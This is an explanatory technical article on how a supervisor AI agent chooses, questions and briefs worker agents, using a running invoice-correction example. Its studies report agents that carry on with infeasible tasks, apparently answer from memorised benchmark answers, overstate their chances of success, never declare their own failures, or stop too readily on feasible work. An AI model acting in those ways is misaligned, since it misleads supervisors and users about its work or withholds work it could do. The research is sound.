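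The researchers ran each combination of supervisor, benchmark and condition only once. Gemini 3 Flash gave 22 more correct answers out of 133, which is probably too many for chance alone, though it is also the largest improvement among well over a hundred comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave six to nine fewer correct answers in all four profile conditions, but all four comparisons use the same run without profiles, so one unusually good run without profiles could have produced all four losses.

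The ceiling is 15 to 31 points above the actual scores, but this gap overstates how much choosing workers better could help. The researchers assumed that the supervisor hands over the entire task, that the worker understands it perfectly, and that the worker succeeds as often as it did on the tasks set aside. If workers reached only 70% of those success rates, the gap would shrink to 6 to 19 points. Much of the gap also comes from weak supervisors handing everything to a strong model. MiniMax-M2.5 could rise from 17% to 80% on GAIA this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 93% alone, had almost nothing to gain. A developer could get most of that improvement by making Gemini 3.1 Pro the supervisor, without using any profiles.

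DecisionBench also tests only competence. Its profiles contain success rates and costs, but they wouldn't show that A can't write to the invoice table. A supervisor can therefore use them only to choose among workers that have passed the comparison of tools and permissions.

DecisionBench gives moderate support for choosing workers by measured profiles rather than public claims, and weaker support for letting the supervisor open those profiles on request. It gives no reason to expect better results where supervisors rarely delegate.

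### A case where measured profiles helped

Arya and Jain tested their advice on jobs with much more delegation. On ten new web applications, the expensive model scored an average of 70.2 out of 100 alone and 75.6 when it could delegate freely to the cheap one. With advice based on the measured scores and δ set to 0.75, it scored 78.5. On 23 command-line tasks with a different pair of models, the expensive model passed 54.3% both alone and when delegating freely, and 60.9% with the advice.

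These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. The researchers ran each command-line task twice, so 60.9% is 28 passes in 46 runs, and 54.3% is 25. Giving the expensive model only the list of subtasks, with no worker, led to 27 passes, so most of the gain may have come from better planning. On the web applications, two lower settings of δ gave scores of 65.4 and 72.9, both below free delegation, so a developer who chose either one would have done better with no advice.

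The result may differ from DecisionBench's because the profiles informed a different decision. Here the supervisor had only one worker, so the worker's profile helped the supervisor decide which subtasks to hand over rather than which of ten workers to choose. The scores also came from the same kind of job as the test. By contrast, a commercial router that used a short description of each model to send the whole job to one of them scored 60.5 on the web applications, well below the expensive model alone.

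### Trained routers

A developer can train a model to choose workers instead of giving a supervisor profiles to read. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many assignments and training makes the choices that lead to correct answers at low cost more likely. The model stores what it learns about the workers in its parameters, where nobody can easily read or correct it.

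*SkillOrchestra* compares the two approaches on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. Its system used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the supervisor. At each step, this model identified the skills needed and looked up each worker's measured success rates and costs in a handbook. The comparison system was ToolOrchestra, which trains its supervisor by reinforcement learning. Both supervisors had the same models and tools available.

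| Supervisor | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the handbook | 84.3% | $73 |
| ToolOrchestra, trained | 76.3% | $93 |
| GPT-5, with instructions only | 74.6% | $120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions only | 77.9% | $758 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions only | 78.9% | $1,729 |

The handbook did better than training in this comparison, and a small model using it outperformed much larger ones. On 100 of the questions, removing the handbook cut accuracy from 85% to 71%. But the handbook also contains advice on when to search, write code or answer, so the success rates may account for only part of the gain. The handbook's developers also ran the comparison, and the models date from 2025.

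Training can teach a router to rely too heavily on one worker. In the same paper, another trained router, Router-R1, sent 98% of its calls to a single large model. But the trained routers in *xRouter* (2025) used a wide range of models and selected different ones for different tasks. A more lasting disadvantage is that a trained router may need retraining when a worker's model changes, whereas a team can update a profile by running new trials.

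Most research on trained routers studies the simpler problem of choosing one model for an entire request, and the gains there are modest. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods using 33 models and 21 datasets, and found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that benchmark averaged 68.0% and the best routers about 71.9%, while choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have scored 91.6%. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found similar gaps of 10.6 to 29.4 points between the best routers and perfect choices on five benchmarks, and very different routers scored almost the same.

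A simple table that assigns a model to each type of task may capture much of the achievable gain. In Lee's test, the best single model failed 29 questions that another model answered correctly in both runs. Assigning one model to each of seven task types fixed 21 of the 29. Using Lee's final table, which also considered the question's language, the assigned models answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. Lee tested the assignments on the same questions used to choose them, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

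For the invoices, such a table needs only four rows:

| Subtask | Worker | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong entries | A | Share of known errors found in a trial |
| Work out the correct amounts | A or B | Accuracy on invoices with known answers |
| Save the amounts | B | Permission check, then a write to the copied database |
| Look up a supplier's address | C | Accuracy on suppliers with known addresses |

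A developer could fill in this table after one afternoon of trials and update it whenever a worker's model changes. A trained router would be worth considering only if it beat the table by more than the variation between runs, on invoices used in neither the trials nor the router's training.

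## Asking the worker whether it can do the subtask

A supervisor can ask a worker whether it can do the subtask, even when a trial on 20 invoices would reveal little about a bill in an unfamiliar format, or when it has neither trials nor records for another company's worker. Asking takes only a message, and the worker can consider details of the subtask that no profile covers. But its answer helps only if it judges its own abilities well.

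### Bids in the Contract Net Protocol

Computer scientists had a procedure for this long before LLMs. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for a network of computers with no central controller. A computer with a task to hand out is the task's manager, and one that takes it on is a contractor. They reach an agreement in three steps:

1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
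2. **Bid.** Each computer checks whether it meets the conditions. If it does and it is idle, it can send a bid with the requested information.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and sends the task to the best bidder, or to several.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager without sensors announces a task with the conditions "MUST-HAVE SENSOR" and "MUST-HAVE POSITION AREA A". Each bid lists the bidder's position and sensors, and the manager picks a group of bidders that covers the area.

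If nobody bids, the manager can't tell whether the other agents are busy or unable to do the task, so it can request an immediate reply, such as BUSY or INELIGIBLE. It would wait and try again if they reply BUSY, and might loosen the conditions if they reply INELIGIBLE. If the announcement for the invoice corrections required permission to update invoices, worker A should reply INELIGIBLE.

Smith's bids mostly contained facts that a computer could read from its own settings, such as which sensors it had. An LLM's bid usually also includes a prediction of how well it will do the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the protocol to LLM agents and has each agent give a confidence score for the task. It warns that models often overestimate themselves, and recommends that each bid also include the agent's success rate on similar tasks.

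An auction can reward that overestimation. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their success on 93 software tasks, then used the predictions to simulate bids. A model that failed would pay a $2 penalty, so the lowest price at which it expected to break even was

b = (cost + 2(1 − p)) / p,

where p is its predicted chance of success and "cost" is what it expected to spend on tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). Gemini 3 Pro's average prediction was 92.9%, which gives a price of about $0.15 before token costs. GPT-5.2's was 63.2%, which gives about $1.16. The most the buyer would pay was a random amount between $0 and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although each model could solve 80.6% of the tasks.

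"Can you do this?" combines two questions that a supervisor should ask separately: whether the worker has the necessary tools, which somebody can check, and whether it will succeed with them, which is a prediction.

### "Do you have the tools?"

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested the question about tools on a large scale. Their method, FeasiGen, turns solvable tasks into infeasible ones by removing tools:

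1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt tasks that each come with a fixed set of tools.
2. Software lists the tools that each successful run used and keeps those that appear in every list. These are the critical tools.
3. It removes the critical tools and leaves the rest.

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools in three successful runs, and T is the full set, the agent under test gets

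T′ = T − (S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃).

Suppose one run looked up invoices by number, another by supplier and a third by date, but all three saved their changes with `update_invoice`. FeasiGen would remove only `update_invoice`.

This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 originals in four benchmarks. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In some of the others, another tool could do the same job, as when the method removed a dictionary but left a search engine.

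Nine models then received the tasks, with instructions to judge first whether their tools were sufficient. If not, they were to reply "STOP" and name what was missing, without falling back on their own knowledge or unrelated tools. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model never stopped. The table shows averages across the four benchmarks, and its token counts come from infeasible tasks only.

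| Model | False continue rate | Success on the original tasks | Tokens if it stopped | Tokens if it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
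| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Even the best model missed almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks, despite having a list of the remaining tools and an instruction to check it. Going ahead used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The customer service tasks in τ-bench were especially difficult, and seven of the nine models went ahead on 67% to 99% of them. These tasks involve several turns of conversation and long chains of tool calls, so the missing tool may not be needed until late in the job.

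A model could score a perfect 0% false continue rate by refusing every task. To rule this out, we would need to know how often each model stopped on feasible tasks, which Cheng and colleagues don't report separately. Their combined score treats a wrongful stop and a failed attempt alike. The two models with the lowest false continue rates also completed the fewest original tasks. These models may have stopped too readily, although other kinds of failure could produce the same pattern.

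Some of the false continues may also be less serious than they sound. With its reasoning mode on, the largest Qwen model sometimes suggested outside services the user could try instead of replying "STOP". A supervisor reading that reply might well realise that a tool was missing. But when the researchers read 100 of the runs they had classed as correct answers to infeasible tasks, they found that in 91 the model had answered without calling the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. However, for every model and benchmark, their count of correct answers equals the number of runs that went ahead, so it is unclear how many of those answers were actually correct.

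Reasoning mode reduced the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest Qwen model. Model size didn't reliably predict the rate. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the 405B model went ahead much more often than the 70B one.

Having one model plan the work and another carry it out brought a bigger improvement. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went ahead on 54.6% of infeasible tasks, but only 7.3% when it planned for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B's rate fell from 57.8% to 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. These results are stronger evidence for splitting the work than the one the paper highlights, in which DeepSeek's rate fell from 54.6% to 17.5% when it carried out GPT-5.5's plans. GPT-5.5's rate was already 23.5% when it worked alone, so much of that fall probably comes from using a better judge.

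The researchers suggest that a planner has to work out which capabilities the task requires before any agent calls a tool, which reveals any that are missing. This explanation is plausible, but they ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that wrongly rejected half of the feasible ones would have looked just as good.

A supervisor could use the same idea by asking the worker which tool and action each step needs, then having code check the answer against the worker's settings. This should be more reliable than asking for a yes or no, because the model only has to describe the work. It would also catch missing permissions like worker A's, which FeasiGen doesn't test for.

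A worker might recognise that a task is infeasible and still attempt it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) therefore measures recognition and stopping separately. It uses a side question to obtain the probability that a task is feasible, and the answer does not affect whether the working agent stops.

### "Will you succeed?"

A worker can be overconfident about its chances of success, and its predictions can also fail to separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Overconfidence is its average predicted success rate minus its actual success rate. The second ability, called discrimination, is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

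A worker can do well on overconfidence and badly on AUROC. If it estimates a 90% chance of success on every subtask and succeeds at 90% of them, its overconfidence is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its estimates don't help in deciding which subtasks to give it.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used three experiments to measure how overconfident models are and how well they distinguish tasks they can solve from tasks they can't. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve. Newer Claude models did better than older ones on both measures, but the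 Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine work contracts in a row. If it accepted one, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could see all its earlier results. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

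0.5a − 0.5b = (a − b)/2.

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A perfect judge of its own ability would earn 50 cents per contract.

By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet had become more cautious, but its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at judging which tasks it could do. Its predictions of success had fallen only a little. All the models' choices were fairly consistent with their own predictions, so their poor decisions came mainly from excessive optimism.

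This suggests that a supervisor should include the cost of failure in the question and ask for a decision as well as a percentage. But the contracts may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because the original set contained only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and, after every tool call, predicted whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first step. The models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their success than the others.

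### Before the work or after it

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder software tasks, 100 of them from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run code. It estimated once before the work and once after reviewing the finished patch (the change to the code). In a third condition, it had to search the patch for bugs before estimating. Each cell gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

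| Model and actual success rate | Before the work | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70%; 0.62 | 73%; 0.58 | 61%; 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64%; 0.64 | 61%; 0.55 | 47%; 0.64 |

All nine averages are far too high. Gemini overestimated the most, predicting a 99% success rate before the work and 77% after reviewing its patches, when its actual rate was 22%.

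For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewer had more information. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it doubted that anyone could find the right name for a browser setting without outside documentation. After seeing a neat patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

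This is only weak evidence that asking early is better. There were so few successes that the 95% intervals for AUROC are wide. GPT's is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant, and most of these scores are compatible with chance. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help.

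Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed. A supervisor that stopped the worker whenever confidence dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

### Results for other models and tasks

On easier tasks, most models were underconfident instead. In Fradkin and Krishnan's test, all six models succeeded on 75% to 81% of the tasks, and their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Only Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident, by about 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 had predicted 76.5% and GPT-5.2 had predicted 63.2%.

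Comparing the two studies suggests that predictions change too little with task difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 percentage points higher on the easier set than on the hard one, but its average prediction was only about 13 points higher. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tools differed.

The underconfidence may also come partly from the question's wording. Fradkin and Krishnan asked about "one attempt", but they took the success rates from runs in which the model could test and revise its code. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 under those conditions and only 24 when it had to submit each patch without testing it. A supervisor should therefore tell the worker which tools it will have, how long it can take and whether it can retry. The supervisor shouldn't rely on the worker's estimates of its token use, though, because GPT-5.2 predicted about 2,900 tokens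 per task and used about 25,000.

On research tasks, asking a worker for its confidence at the end seems to work much better than asking halfway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, search the web for answers to difficult questions. The models' confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but at most 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence halfway through often concerned an approach they later dropped. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents changed course less often, the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78.

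The contrast with Kaddour and colleagues' findings may come from what the agent can observe. An agent that finds a page confirming its answer has good evidence that it succeeded, while a reviewer that can't run the code has to judge whether a patch looks right. For the invoices, B could read the 40 entries back from the database, so its confidence should be more reliable after that check than before it.

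A more capable worker isn't necessarily more likely to report its own failures. In *CURA* (2026), which tests alarms for agents that operate computers, a weak agent completed 113 of 361 tasks and declared failure 142 times. A stronger one completed 290 and never declared failure, although it failed the other 71.

### What a yes or a no is worth

A supervisor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a worker's answer should change the supervisor's expectations. Suppose the worker can complete 35% of the subtasks it might receive, which was GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' test. Suppose it also says "yes" to 62% of the subtasks it can't do, which is the share of predictions on failed tasks that were 70% or higher across the test's three models and all its methods. Finally, suppose it says "yes" to 90% of the subtasks it can do, which is an invented figure.

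| Out of 1,000 subtasks | Worker says yes | Worker says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do them | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| It can't do them | 403 | 247 | 650 |
| Total | 718 | 282 | 1,000 |

The chance of success is 315/718, or about 44%, if the worker says yes, and 35/282, or about 12%, if it says no. A no lowers the supervisor's estimate by 23 points, while a yes raises it by only nine, and the worker will still probably fail after saying yes.

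How useful a no is depends heavily on the 90% figure, which is invented. If the worker said "yes" to only 70% of the subtasks it can do, the chance of success would be about 38% after a yes and 30% after a no, so the answer would barely matter. A developer can measure both rates by asking the question before each trial task and recording the result.

The same answer also means something different when it comes from a reliable worker. If worker B corrects a single invoice properly 98% of the time and has the same two rates of saying "yes", it would still succeed about 93% of the time after saying "no". Most of its refusals would be wrong, so a supervisor that believed them all would withhold work that B could have done. The supervisor would do better to treat a "no" as a reason to look for a specific obstacle, as the next section explains.

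### Making the answers more useful

The easiest remedy is to show the worker its record. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model its pass rate on the other tasks, its usual over- or underconfidence, and how much it tended to underestimate its token use. The average predicted success rate rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, and the calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates) fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

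The simulated auctions didn't improve, however, and average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. In a live test on 50 tasks, the models solved 23 when they bid for work and 28 when they bid with their records in view. A central model that assigned the work without bids solved 27. These differences could be noise, because an earlier run of the ordinary auction solved 29. So there is no good evidence yet that bidding works better than having a central model assign the work.

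Instead of asking the worker to correct itself, a developer can correct its answers afterwards. Platt scaling fits a curve to past predictions and outcomes,

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(us + v)),

where s is the worker's stated confidence, p′ is the corrected probability, and u and v are numbers chosen to match the record. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, Kaddour and colleagues report that this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

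Recalibration can't improve discrimination. As Li and colleagues point out, a correction that keeps the predictions in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT's corrected predictions would be correct on average, but most would be near its overall success rate of 35%, so they would be of little use for picking out the tasks it will fail.

Recalibration is more useful for comparing workers, because B and C may succeed at very different rates when both report 90% confidence. *Agora* (2026), an auction system for LLM agents, uses calibrated confidence in its bids for this purpose. It needs one extra query for every eligible pair of subtask and worker, so 20 subtasks with ten eligible workers each would take 200 extra queries. The developer also has to fit each worker's calibration curve on similar work, because a correction based on hard tasks would make a worker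 look much too weak on easy ones.

A second agent that looks for obstacles can add new information, but it costs more. Kaddour and colleagues' bug search lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review, and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT, estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so recalibration would have worked better and cost less. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failures, which is what a supervisor wants, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

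The bug search found real problems. One patch that failed had added a field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the agent looking for bugs noticed that later code would leave the new field out of the results and gave it 25%.

A supervisor could try the same approach before assigning the invoices, by giving A's settings to another agent and asking it why A might fail. Kaddour and colleagues searched for flaws only in finished patches, so this use is untested. Asking several models to vote is less promising. In 87% of cases, their three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

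Finally, developers can train a model to predict its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does this with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent states its confidence c that the whole task will succeed. When the task ends, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns a reward that includes

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, the expected value of this term is

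1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. With a 35% chance of success, stating 35% earns about 0.77 on average and stating 90% earns about 0.47. The agent therefore gains nothing from exaggerating, unlike an agent that scores points only for correct answers.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in three simulated environments that included household tasks and online shopping. On recorded runs, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of that gain may not reflect self-knowledge, because a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. When the agent trained on its own live runs of the household tasks, the gain in AUROC over the first three steps was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

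The trained agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and it could do this from the first step. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting which tasks will fail is more useful for assigning work, because the supervisor has to choose before any attempt begins. But this training requires access to the model's parameters and many jobs with confirmed outcomes, so a developer can't use it on another company's worker.

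## Confirming the assignment and handling a refusal

A worker may predict that it will succeed at a task without having agreed to do it, so before work starts the supervisor still has to confirm what the worker will do, which tools it will use and what it will leave undone. This requires a brief that the worker can object to and a reply that code can check.

### Writing the brief

Much of the brief comes from the requirement list. For worker A, it could look like this:

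```text
Goal: Correct 40 wrong amounts in the invoice table, so that
  tomorrow's supplier statements are right.
Known so far: The 40 invoice numbers below don't match the bills.
  We have ruled out rounding errors.
Inputs: 40 invoice numbers and the suppliers' bills.
Permitted actions: Read the invoice table. Change the amount in
  these 40 entries. No deletions and no emails.
Done when: The 40 entries in the database match the bills.
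  A spreadsheet of corrections does not count.
If a tool or permission is missing: Stop and name it.
  Do not use a substitute.
You may decline all or part of this task. Give the reason and
  list what you can still do.
Before you start: List each step with the tool and permission it
  needs. Change nothing until you receive confirmation.
```

The first two lines give the worker enough background to notice a mistake in the rest. *SearchSwarm* (2026) presents a system for long research jobs in which the supervisor writes briefs as if to a new collaborator. The supervisor explains why the subtask matters, what is known, what remains uncertain and which approaches have already failed.

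The "Done when" line rules out A's earlier substitute, a spreadsheet of correct amounts. Without that line, A could mistake the spreadsheet for the finished task.

The right to decline is meant to counter agents' tendency to obey. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that this zone is very wide in current models, which comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Adding a sentence to the brief that allows refusal probably won't change this much by itself, since agents told to report problems still left many failures unreported in tests by Guo and colleagues. No experiment appears to have measured the effect of an explicit right to decline.

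### Reading the assignment back

The brief ends with a request for a read-back, in which the worker restates the subtask, its means and its limits before starting. Pilots read back instructions from air traffic control so that the controller can catch a misheard altitude before the plane climbs to it.

Worker A might read back, "I can list the 40 corrections, with the old amount, the new amount and the page of the bill. I cannot enter them because that needs `update_invoice`, and my account can only read the invoice table. I have not changed anything."

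If A had replied "Understood", the supervisor would have learned nothing, because A could send that reply whether it planned to change the database, fill in a spreadsheet or do something else. A worker that says "Understood" to every subtask is equally likely to say it whether or not it can do the work, so by Bayes' rule the reply doesn't change the probability of success.

Code can check a read-back that names exact tools and permissions. Let Q be the pairs of tool and action that the worker says it will use. As before, R is the set of pairs the subtask requires, and T ∩ P is the set the worker has both the tools and the permission for. The read-back passes if

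R ⊆ Q ⊆ T ∩ P.

The first half catches a worker that has left out a required step, and the second catches one that plans to use something it doesn't have.

| Reply | Pairs in Q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Understood" | None | Fails: both required pairs are missing |
| A takes "correct" to mean "work out the right amounts" | Read invoices | Fails: A doesn't plan to update anything |
| A's read-back above | Read invoices, update invoices | Fails: A's account can't update |
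| B lists both steps | Read invoices, update invoices | Passes |
| B also plans to look up exchange rates | Read invoices, update invoices, read exchange rates | Fails if B can't read the rates; otherwise the supervisor should ask why B needs them |

The supervisor should already have found A's missing permission by comparing R with T ∩ P. The read-back is more useful for finding misunderstandings and gaps in the supervisor's list. If B has noticed that some bills are in euros and asks for exchange rates, its request reflects what the task needs more accurately than R did.

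Comparing a read-back with the brief won't catch an error in the brief itself. If the supervisor names the wrong supplier, B will repeat the wrong name and pass this check. The supervisor should therefore also compare the read-back with the user's original request.

### What experiments show

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test read-back directly by comparing workers that restate their assignments with workers that start immediately. The evidence for it comes from tests of related methods.

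The closest is AgentAsk, in which Lin and colleagues placed a separate model between agents to read each message and ask one of them a question if something looked wrong. They added it to four multi-agent systems and tested each on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems. A small model trained for the job raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7. On one set of arithmetic problems, the small model added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost.

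A single question resolved 82.5% of data gaps, where the worker lacked information, but only 49.5% of capability gaps, where the worker was a poor match for the task. This difference makes sense because a worker can use a missing unit as soon as it receives it, while no answer will give A write access. The agents doing the work all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so newer agents may gain less. *MAC* (2025) also compares ways of asking for clarification in a multi-agent system, but its agents question the user rather than each other.

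Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, tested a more formal agreement between pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. One agent proposes what each will do, and the other replies ACCEPT, REJECT, or COUNTER with an alternative. Code checks that the two agents' tasks are compatible before either acts, and afterwards inspects inventories and chests to see whether each did its part.

In one test with two agents, one agent revised its proposal after feedback on which of them should do the crafting. With correct feedback, the pair completed 419 of 480 tasks. With feedback that named the wrong arrangement, they completed none, although they reached 403 agreements and carried them all out. Agreement between a supervisor and a worker therefore shows only that they have the same plan. The feedback came from fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would judge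 when to reject a proposal.

### Structured replies and A2A task states

A supervisor's code can handle a refusal more easily if workers choose from a fixed set of replies. Five replies cover most cases: accept, accept in part, decline with a reason, need input, and need authorisation.

The A2A protocol has no such set, but it does give each task a state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine for version 1.0. `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` and `REJECTED` are final. `INPUT_REQUIRED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED` pause the task, `SUBMITTED` and `WORKING` mean that it is under way, and `UNSPECIFIED` means that its state is unknown. A developer could map the replies to them like this:

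| Reply | Example | Task state | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | B can do both steps | `INPUT_REQUIRED` until the supervisor confirms the read-back, then `WORKING` | No |
| Accept in part | A can list the corrections but not enter them | `INPUT_REQUIRED`, with A's offer in the status message | No |
| Decline with a reason | C has no database tool | `REJECTED` | Yes |
| Need input | The bill for one invoice is missing | `INPUT_REQUIRED` | No |
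| Need authorisation | B's database login has expired | `AUTH_REQUIRED` | No |

The worker pauses even a task it has accepted because, by default, A2A's call for sending a message returns only when the task pauses or ends. A worker that went straight to `WORKING` could finish the job before the supervisor saw its read-back. `SUBMITTED` doesn't help, because it means only that the worker has received and acknowledged the task, as a reply of "Understood" would.

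Google Cloud defines `AUTH_REQUIRED` as a need for authentication, which means proving who the caller is, so it is narrower than "need authorisation" suggests. It fits B, whose login has expired. A's login works but doesn't allow updates, so A should use `INPUT_REQUIRED` if someone might grant the permission and `REJECTED` if not.

Tomašev and colleagues criticise A2A for having no structured way to negotiate a task's scope before a worker commits to it, so agents have to negotiate in free text. A team can partly fix this for its own workers by putting the read-back in the status message as structured data. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a field in which the supervisor lists the evidence it will require, so that a worker unable to supply it has to decline at the start. For the invoices, the evidence could be a log of 40 successful writes.

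The supervisor can't reopen a task that has reached a final state. As Ghumare explains, a message to such a task returns an error, so the supervisor has to create a new task. The new message can refer to the old task by its ID, but a worker at another company may have no way to look that up, so the brief should repeat anything the worker needs. An A2A agent can also reply with a plain message and create no task. The supervisor's code should treat such a reply as unconfirmed, even if it sounds positive.

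### Deciding what to do after a refusal

The right response depends on the reason, so "I can't do this" should lead to one follow-up question about what is missing.

| Reason | What the supervisor does next | What has to change before it tries again |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or permission | Checks the claim against the settings, then changes the worker, splits the subtask or arranges access | The worker, the subtask or the access |
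| Missing or unclear input | Looks for the answer in the user's request, and asks the user if it isn't there | The brief |
| Too difficult | Compares the claim with the worker's record, then tries a smaller piece or a stronger worker | The size of the subtask or the worker |
| Busy or out of budget | Waits, or uses another worker | The worker's state |
| Conflict with a limit set by the user | Asks the user which instruction takes priority | The user's instructions |

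A's partial acceptance falls in the first row, so the supervisor splits the subtask between A and B.

The last column also helps prevent the supervisor from sending the same subtask back unchanged. For each refusal, the software can store the worker and its model version, the required pairs, the inputs, the available tools and permissions, and the reason. It then blocks a new assignment if all of these match and the reason is unresolved. The record should leave out the wording of the brief, because a model can rephrase a request without changing the task.

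Enforcing this rule in code is safer than adding "A has already declined" to the supervisor's prompt. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares ways of keeping an agent's actions consistent with the current state of a long task. At every task size, a written checklist of that state failed for both open models tested, and extra reasoning at each turn fixed the problem only for a frontier model. The strictest method it compares is a gate that blocks any action that conflicts with the recorded state.

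A subtask can also circulate among workers that are all barely suited to it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees to discourage this in a market of agents. Within one company, limiting the number of reassignments is simpler. For instance, the supervisor could stop and ask a person after two refusals for different reasons.

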